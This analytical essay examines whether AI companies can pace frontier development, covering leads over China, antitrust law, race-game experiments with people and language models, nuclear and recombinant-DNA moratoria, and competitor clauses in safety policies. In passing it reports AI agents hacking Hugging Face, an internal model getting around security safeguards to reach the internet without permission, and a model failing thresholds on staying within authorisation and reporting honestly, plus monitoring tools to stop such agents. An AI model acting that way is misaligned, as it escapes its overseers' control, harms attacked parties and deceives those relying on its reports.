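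Whether a joint lead is long enough depends on how much time safety work needs. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and a lead of six to twelve months provides that only at its upper end. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so a pause among American companies could not be enough without an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If China was determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing to China.

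### Whether followers depend on leaders

These calculations assume that the follower keeps its speed when the leaders stop. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those built on domestic chips, talent and data, and those derived from the United States. The second group includes capabilities gained through smuggled chips, espionage, the use of American models in research, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

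If the leaders stop with a nine-month lead and the follower then loses a third of its speed, the follower closes the gap by only two thirds of a month each month. Catching up takes 9 ÷ ⅔ = 13.5 months. At the same reduced speed, a six-month lead lasts nine months and a twelve-month lead lasts 18, which would be well within Amodei's range.

The evidence of dependence is strongest for chips. A 2026 paper by Anthropic describes a substantial American lead in computing power, although Chinese developers are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. The Decoder reports the paper's estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% of Nvidia's computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that America had about ten times as much computing power as China in 2025 and that its lead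 was growing. Chinese companies may get additional computing power by smuggling chips and renting data centres abroad, but this also leaves them dependent on foreign supply.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, had already told the Senate that China used distillation to compensate for its shortage of computing power (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the practice and uses this evidence to argue for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026). The number of exchanges shows that rivals wanted Claude's outputs, but it doesn't measure how much slower their progress would have been without them.

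Efficient engineering could explain equally well why the gap in models is small despite a large gap in chips. Chan testified to a House committee that Chinese developers have made efficiency central to their research. Alibaba and Moonshot, for instance, have pushed quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. A follower would keep such skills if the leaders stopped. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that borrowing also runs in both directions, with prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. That is weak evidence against Chinese dependence, since a company may choose a weaker model because it is cheap.

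The extra 4.5 months in the example also depend on what kind of pause the leaders choose. If they stop training but keep selling their best models, the follower can still distil those models and may catch up in nine months after all. Distillation would stop helping only when the follower tried to overtake them. Withholding the models from release would slow the follower sooner but cost the leaders more revenue. Chip controls work in either case, although at first they do little about chips the follower already has.

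Amodei relies partly on chip controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises him as saying that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on chips. Mowshowitz agrees on these points.

### Competition law

To use their joint lead, American companies would first have to agree to do so, and antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn "naked" restraints, such as a plan among competitors to produce less, without examining whether they did any harm. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. An agreement to release weaker models, or to delay releases, could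 look like a plan to produce less.

Safety is a hard defence to make under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap work would endanger the public. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably prevents regulators from weighing safety against lost competition.

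Under antitrust law, a company may still slow down by itself, which is why Altman could say that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Companies may also jointly ask for a law that slows all of them, and obeying such a law requires no agreement between them. A narrow common standard for testing models is probably safe too. The difficulty begins when one company promises to pause if three others do. In the five-developer example, that exchange of promises makes the pact stable, but it is also the clearest evidence of an agreement. Jointly refusing to deal with a rival that won't pause would create a further risk, because antitrust law also restricts group boycotts.

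Legal risk therefore makes joining less worthwhile. If it lowers each member's payoff by 0.2, the members of a four-developer pact in the original example gain nothing, and they need the fifth developer even without leakage.

Agreeing to slow AI development carries legal risk, and customers have already sued. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), published nine days after Amodei's September essay, describes a suit alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Similar public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement, since each company may have decided separately.

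Earlier in 2026, before the essay appeared, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies at one stage of negotiations over the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by established companies to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of the companies' market power, called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

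Most of the experts whom the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted in November also opposed a formal exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that suppress competition. Many would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as a business review letter. In these letters, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. A letter would reduce the risk of a government lawsuit but would not stop private customers from suing.

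Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would set limits on pacing, so competitors would not need to agree among themselves. The law would also bind American companies that would have refused to join an agreement. It would not bind Chinese developers, so the American lead over them would still limit how long a delay could last, unless chip controls or an agreement with China slowed them too.

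## Whether rivals copy restraint or exploit it

When a committed developer slows down, its rivals may slow down too or use the opportunity to get ahead, depending on whether its restraint makes slowing down or racing more attractive to them. The three invented games described earlier include both responses. The table shows how much a rival gains by racing instead of pausing.

| | Committed developer races | Committed developer pauses | Effect of the pause |
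|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 2 | 1 | Racing is less attractive, but the rival still races |
| **Stag hunt** | 2 | −1 | The rival copies the pause |
| **Chicken** | −1 | 1 | The rival exploits the pause |

A rival may copy a pause because it no longer fears that the other developer will overtake it. The pause may also persuade the rival that the danger is real, or set a standard that its own staff, customers and government come to expect it to meet. The rival may instead exploit the pause to win customers and researchers from the paused company, or to take a lead that had seemed out of reach.

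It is hard to tell from outside whether a rival has copied a developer's restraint or exploited it. A rival that slows down may be reacting to an accident that also alarmed the first developer, and one that keeps racing may have planned to anyway. Showing that restraint influenced a rival requires evidence of what the rival would have done if the first developer had not held back.

### People in an AI race game

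In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person ran a company that raced against one other and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. The rules were:

- Safe development moves a company forward by one step, and unsafe development by 1.5.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. After that, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race has nine rounds.
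- The company that has gone further wins 100 points. If they tie, they share the prize.
- Companies also earn a little in each round. Unsafe development earns 1.4 points more than safe development, whatever the rival does.
- A company that wins or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The chance of this is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company was unsafe. If the maximum is 60% and the company was unsafe half the time, the chance is 30%.

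The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Even at 90%, a company gains a lot by exploiting a rival that is always safe. In a nine-round race, two companies that are always safe get 59 points each. If one of them is unsafe in just one round, it wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, so it can expect about 99 points.

Before collecting any data, Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk would affect how often they were unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later, and its members were unsafe somewhat more often than the others. (A figure caption states the opposite, but the paper's statistics agree with this reading.)

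The opponent's last move was a better predictor. Among people who had just made a safe move, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%, which would turn a 50% chance into 65%. The type of analysis that Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, gives a smaller increase of about 33% that narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

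This looks more like copying than exploitation, but people copied recklessness as well as restraint. Domingos and Han also warn that they cannot show that one player's move caused the next, because each move depends on the whole history of the race. A stronger test would secretly pair some people with an opponent that always plays safe and count how many exploit it.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both companies had been safe, people who were further ahead were less likely to become unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. If the effect is real, it slightly favours restraint, because a company that holds back gives its rival the lead, and a rival that feels secure in its lead may take fewer risks.

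### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse*, an August 2026 study, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game against copies of themselves. The table compares four of these models with the human players. The last column shows how much of a statistical model's predictive power came from the opponent's last move.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the opponent's last move |
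|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% | 4% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% | 51% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% | 43% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% | 7% |
| **Humans** | 56% | 48% |

The three Gemini models made unsafe choices between 73% and 83% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano made them about as often as people did, but its choices depended little on its opponent's, so the similar average does not show that it responds to restraint as people do. Claude Opus 5's figure overstates how much it responded to its opponent. It made unsafe choices nearly every time at low risk and almost never at high risk, so its moves matched its opponent's mainly because both copies were responding to the same level of risk.

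Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, like people, gave the most weight to the opponent's last move. But it played only against itself, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat a reckless rival.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. Changing the description of a company's executive from highly risk-averse to highly risk-tolerant raised the rate of unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In races with three to five companies, the two models tested did not become steadily less safe as the number of rivals grew.

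Both experiments leave out much of what matters to companies. The players could not make promises, hire each other's staff or ask a government for help, and a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. The human experiment makes it plausible that people reciprocate restraint even when they could profit from exploiting it. History is better evidence of whether a company's board would do the same with billions of dollars at stake.

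### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. No treaty required them to stop, and nobody inspected their test sites. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union had already said it would not test again unless the Western powers did.

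France was still building its first bomb and refused to join the testing moratorium. It tested the bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960 and had carried out three more tests by the end of April 1961. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September and atmospheric tests the following April.

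In their announcement, the Soviets complained that France, an American ally, had kept testing. Their negotiators had warned about this in the spring, and because France was a Western power, the Soviets could argue that the condition in their own pledge no longer held.

But the timing suggests that the French tests were mostly an excuse. The Soviet Union waited more than 18 months after the first of them, and it could hardly have prepared such a large series in a few weeks. The announcement also cited the crisis over Berlin and Western military preparations. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, writes in his memoirs that Nikita Khrushchev told weapons scientists at a meeting on 10 July 1961 that tests would resume that autumn. By Sakharov's account, Khrushchev's reasons were the international situation and the larger number of tests the United States had carried out.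 Sakharov objected in a note that new tests would mainly help the Americans, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others for meddling in politics.

The nuclear test moratorium lasted a year and a half after France, an outsider, first tested a bomb, but only two weeks after the Soviet Union, a member, resumed testing. France was far behind the other three powers and its first bombs did not threaten their position, whereas the Soviet tests could have changed the military balance. A non-compliant AI developer that is far behind may likewise do more harm by giving committed developers an excuse to break their promises and race than by competing with them.

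President Kennedy concluded that secrecy had been the problem. In March 1962 he told Americans that they had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". The following year, the three powers signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. Each could largely monitor compliance from outside the others' territory. France and China did not sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty survived their tests, perhaps because its members could check on each other and keep improving their weapons underground.

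### The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. The experiments might have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, new toxins or genes from viruses that cause cancer. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique, so some of the field's leaders were restraining themselves.

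Researchers widely observed the moratorium, although no law required it. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it for most experiments with precautions matched to the risk. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

Several differences from the nuclear moratorium may explain the result:

- The moratorium covered a few experiments, so biologists could carry on with most of their work.
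- It lasted about seven months, and everyone knew that a conference would review it.
- The researchers themselves might have been the first to fall ill, so they had a personal reason for caution.
- Most of them depended on public funding and the good opinion of colleagues, and could have lost both by defecting.
- Nobody was yet close to selling a product, and a delay did not threaten any country's security.

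With only one case of each kind, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered most, but an early breach of the later rules suggests that commercial pressure was important. In 1977, when several teams were racing to clone the gene for insulin, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the results once they realised it was uncertified. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists of the 1970s could speak freely because most worked for public institutions, while many now worked for companies that put commercial considerations first.

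The good record also covers only laboratories that other scientists could see. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to apply the new genetics to biological weapons, and an appeal to professional norms was unlikely to restrain it.

AI companies are closer to the nuclear powers in that they have a great deal to lose by falling behind and keep much of their work secret. But they resemble the biologists in that a small group of researchers moves between them and can choose whom to work for. Amodei's case for leading by example depends on that choice.

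### The "race to the top"

In his November essay, Amodei argues that a developer can use competition to spread good practices. A company adopts a responsible practice and shows that it works. The practice attracts talented recruits, and sometimes customers or favourable press, so rivals adopt it too. Amodei calls this the "race to the top" and stresses that he doesn't mean building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI.

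Amodei's main evidence is his own experience with hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures or named examples, and a company may become interested without changing anything. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

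Safety frameworks are the best example of a practice that spread. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But governments were also pushing for them, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example contributed. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and the Seoul commitments required a framework from every signatory.

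Rivals copied the practice of publishing a safety framework, which a company can do without losing a customer. A pause may badly hurt its business, and Anthropic and three of its rivals later weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. The *AI Safety Index* criticized them for this.

Losing staff can put pressure on a company even if they don't go to a more careful rival. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, several senior safety and ethics staff had recently left, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This fits Amodei's account, but the departures may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI's agents had also just attacked Hugging Face.

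Customers are less clearly on the side of restraint. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the September pledges worried some start-ups that depend on the companies' models. Many of the social media replies to the November essays were hostile. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 took the headline of *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) from a user who hoped that Google would crush both Anthropic and OpenAI. People who reply to executives online are not a representative sample of customers, but a rival that promised not to slow down would probably find some buyers.

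Amodei acknowledges that staying in the lead gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the faster race, because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei replies in part that Anthropic has often given up revenue or some of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does so, but not always.

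### What rivals did in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to slow down before the first of Amodei's essays of September and November, which tested whether rivals would follow Anthropic. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Both companies also built tools that can stop an agent when it behaves suspiciously.

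Each company had a recent accident that could explain its caution, so the pauses don't show that one copied the other. A pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI wondered whether the pauses were a success for the employees' July statement, and suggested that next time the companies should act before anything goes wrong.

OpenAI's response to the essays is the best documented:

| Anthropic's step | What OpenAI said | What OpenAI did |
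|---|---|---|
| **Call for pacing, 12 September** | Altman agreed the same day | Delayed training of its most powerful models in September and shelved a new model |
| **Embedded evaluators, promised 12 September** | Altman promised the same | Signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November |
| **Training delay and 14-day wait, announced 30 November** | Proposed limits for the whole industry the same day | No matching delay in the first reports |

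OpenAI copied the embedded evaluators most directly, but gave them less access than Anthropic did. Anthropic had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access by 15 October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed its agreements a month later. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which requires only an independent auditor or evaluator, and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz hopes the agreements are a first phase and not a retreat.

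The difference matters because, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns, evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo is one of OpenAI's four assessors, so it has an interest in better terms, but it published this warning before the agreements.

OpenAI's delays cost it more than the evaluators did, but they are weaker evidence that it was copying Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Late that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra just before its planned release. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reports in *国庆黄金周AI巨头动态* (2026) that the model had missed the company's thresholds for staying within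 its authorisation and reporting honestly what it had done. Some analysts thought the decision made commercial sense, since a serious failure could have driven away corporate customers. OpenAI might therefore have made both decisions even if Anthropic had said nothing.

Meanwhile, the two companies kept competing for customers. Ten days after the September pledges, they released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other, as Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?*. After shelving Astra, OpenAI also launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which 虎嗅网 describes as nearly matching Astra on the main agent tasks at a fifth of the price. A cheaper model does not necessarily advance the frontier, so these releases did not break a promise to pace it. But selling cheaper models helps fund the next advance, and a company can slow its most capable model while competing as hard as ever with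 its other models.

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want the leading developers to agree on those limits and put safeguards in place before each step up in capability. OpenAI commits to less on its own than it asks of the industry. In October, Altman had told employees about three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that getting every frontier developer to agree would be difficult.

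OpenAI did take some steps that would make an agreement easier to check. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies measure capability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI released perplexity data for its models over time. OpenAI also influenced Anthropic. 凤凰网 notes that Amodei, in his November essay, credits OpenAI with assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer.

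The public record for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI consists mostly of statements and pledges. Hassabis and Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay, although Hassabis added that the details still needed work. Berkowitz mentions no endorsement from Meta that day. All three companies signed the White House accord, but it does not require them to slow down. Lotz's report on the November announcements describes delays only at Anthropic and OpenAI. The others may have held models back without saying so, but undisclosed restraint does little to reassure a committed developer.

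Berkowitz found no similar change of mind in China, where developers have continued to release models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Moonshot did not copy the Americans' restraint, but the release is weak evidence that it exploited that restraint, because the company would probably have released the model anyway. The two governments have gone further than the developers, and Amodei welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

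There is no clear case so far of a rival speeding up because Anthropic slowed down. But a rival that wanted to exploit the restraint would have little reason to say so, and the effects of a six-week delay would take months to appear. Anthropic announced its delay only on 30 November, so it is also too early to say whether any rival will match it.

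## Company policies that depend on what competitors do

A committed developer cannot know in advance whether its rivals will copy its restraint or exploit it. Some companies therefore include competitor clauses in their safety policies. These clauses set out how a company's own duties will change if its rivals turn out to be careful or careless.

### How a competitor clause works

A complete clause has four parts. In this invented example, a developer has promised to put strong filters on any model that could help someone make a biological weapon:

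- The trigger is that a rival releases an equally capable model without such filters.
- The evidence is that two outside laboratories test the rival's model and confirm this.
- The change in duty is that the developer may release its own model with weaker filters.
- The limit is that its filters must still block more than the rival's do, and that it must announce the change.

This clause loosens a duty when a rival behaves badly. Other clauses, such as a conditional pause, can tighten a duty when rivals behave well, for instance by requiring the developer to delay a release if every rival delays too.

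Proof that a rival is careless or careful is hard to get. A developer that may loosen its commitments only with proof that a rival is careless will therefore usually stay bound by its original promise, while one that must tighten them only with proof that a rival is careful will usually stay free of the stricter terms.

### Anthropic's exceptions before 2026

A footnote in Anthropic's 2023 policy made one narrow exception to the pledge to pause. The company could imagine loosening its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help in the defence. The exception did not cover ordinary commercial competition, and the company would use it only in consultation with governments.

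Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the main duty. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But another footnote had widened the exception. It now applied if any frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, reasoning that this would add little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

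A careless competitor could therefore release Anthropic from its duties, whereas previously only something like a rogue state could. The footnote set no minimum level of safeguards.

### Why Anthropic changed the default

Before version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic had to apply the full safeguards unless a competitor's conduct released it from that obligation. Version 3.0 requires less of Anthropic by default, but good conduct by competitors can add to its obligations.

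Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which each party's effort achieves little unless the others make the same effort. It argues that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

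When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with competitors. Its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. The political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might never achieve some of the later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND describes security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

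These reasons explain why the old policy might soon have forced Anthropic to stop. But a company that can't build a safeguard can still decline to build the model that needs it, so only the collective-action argument explains why stopping would have been wrong. The case for rewriting the policy therefore depends mainly on a claim about rivals.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two differ more for more dangerous models. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation for the industry whatever other developers do. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.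 For these models, Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep and analyse comprehensive logs, test its models and safeguards more thoroughly, and publish risk reports, but it declines to guarantee the result.

### The three scenarios

Appendix A of the policy describes three scenarios in which competitors' conduct adds to Anthropic's duties. Their wording is unchanged in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

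Two of the scenarios apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. These two scenarios therefore create no duty over a model that could help make a biological weapon but could not automate research. Anthropic has revised the threshold twice since February, and now says it would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research while other factors slowed it, leaving overall progress no faster than before.

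If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, its policy requires it to make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and to delay development and deployment until it can. This duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. As a hypothetical example, suppose Anthropic leads by four months, counts any lead over one month as significant, and needs six months to finish the safety work. If it stops development completely and its competitors keep their pace, the duty lapses after three months, when the safety work is half done.

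If there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall protection, as far as it can judge. It must delay until it does.

This duty is fragile because its condition must hold for all such rivals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are five of them, that each has an independent 90% chance of being careful, and that a careful rival has an 80% chance of being able to prove it. There is a 59% chance that all five are careful, but only a 19% chance that all five are careful and can prove it.

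Under **general upleveling**, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could adopt it for roughly what it costs that competitor, or less. Anthropic need not delay anything in the meantime. This is the weakest of the three duties, but it applies to models of any capability, and one competitor with a better safeguard is enough to trigger it even if every other rival is careless.

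A monitoring system at OpenAI shows how Anthropic's policy might work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the system checks every token (a short piece of text) that a model processes, aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and uses about 20% more computing. If this system were clearly better than Anthropic's own monitoring, its high cost would not excuse Anthropic from matching it, because the policy compares Anthropic's cost with OpenAI's, not with Anthropic's budget.

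### Close rivals, at least one of them careless

Taken together, the scenarios give Anthropic these duties:

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| **No rival is close to a highly capable model** | Delay until it can make a strong safety argument or its lead runs out |
| **Rivals are close, and all can show they are careful** | Match their protection, delaying if necessary |
| **Rivals are close, and at least one is careless or can't show otherwise** | No duty to delay |
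| **A rival has a better safeguard at a similar cost** | Make a significant effort to match it, with no duty to delay |

The situation in the third row is probably the most common, and Anthropic gave it as its reason for the rewrite. Amodei says the leading American companies are only a few months apart, and the Future of Life Institute's July index gave three of nine developers a failing grade. One close competitor that keeps its safety work secret is enough to create this situation, even if the work is excellent.

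Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had no specific provision for pausing when none of its three scenarios applied. Version 3.1, of 2 April, clarified that Anthropic can still be more cautious outside those scenarios. Anthropic describes the changes in that version as mostly clarifications. In the current wording, the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no scenario applies. Like other promises to consider a pause, this one is almost impossible to check.

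Anthropic does bind itself to a procedure. It must disclose in its regular risk reports when a model poses a significant absolute risk (the total chance of catastrophe that its own systems create), even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If it goes ahead partly because this added, or marginal, risk is low, it must also use the report to compare its models with competitors', explain how much the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must approve the report in addition to the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy.

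Anthropic's delay, announced in November, shows that it will sometimes hold back when it has no duty to. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Neither reason depends on what competitors do. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But that is a promise in an essay, and it would not apply if Anthropic thought safe AI was possible in general but doubted that its next model was safe.

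### OpenAI's clause

A clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does the opposite, loosening OpenAI's duties when a rival is careless. The framework covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a capability as High if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and as Critical if it opens a new route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

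The trigger is that another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards in that area, on four conditions:

1. It can "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done.
2. It judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support this claim.

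These are the most precise conditions in any of the loosening clauses, but they limit loosening least when the rival's model is open-weight. OpenAI could easily test such a model and confirm that its safeguards were missing. The developer cannot recall it, so the trigger would be permanent. Since users can often remove an open model's safeguards, almost any protection that OpenAI kept would be stronger. Only the judgement about overall risk would prevent a large reduction in OpenAI's safeguards. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight models recently trailed the best public ones by about three months, so a rival could trigger the clause soon after OpenAI first needed the safeguards.

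The framework also lets OpenAI take rivals into account in a less visible way. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not say in the framework whether this baseline risk can justify weaker safeguards. If it can, a rival's carelessness could influence an ordinary release decision without the public acknowledgement that the competitor clause requires.

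The clause may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but on 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. OpenAI was still applying the framework two weeks later, when *Path to Astra* rated Astra, then an upcoming model, as the company's first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards and did not treat its competitors' conduct as a reason for weaker ones.

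### Other companies

Google DeepMind set a looser condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some protections for the whole industry because they would do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopted them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too, but did not specify how many others, what evidence it would need or how much weaker its own protections could become. Google DeepMind (2025) has since added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, and could naturally use them to state how much competitors' conduct affected the outcome.

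The policies that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in early 2025 had no separate clause about competitors. But rivals can still affect these companies' duties, because all three judged a model's danger partly by what it adds to the tools people already have. Microsoft explicitly counted open-weight models among those tools.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has a 5% chance of making a certain weapon with existing tools and a 25% chance with a company's new model. If the company's policy requires safeguards for any model that raises the chance by at least 10 percentage points, the new model needs them. If a rival then releases an open-weight model that gives the novice a 20% chance, the company's model adds only 5 points and no longer needs safeguards. This has the same effect as a clause that lets the company loosen its safeguards in response to competitors, but without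 requiring it to announce the change or keep a minimum level of protection.

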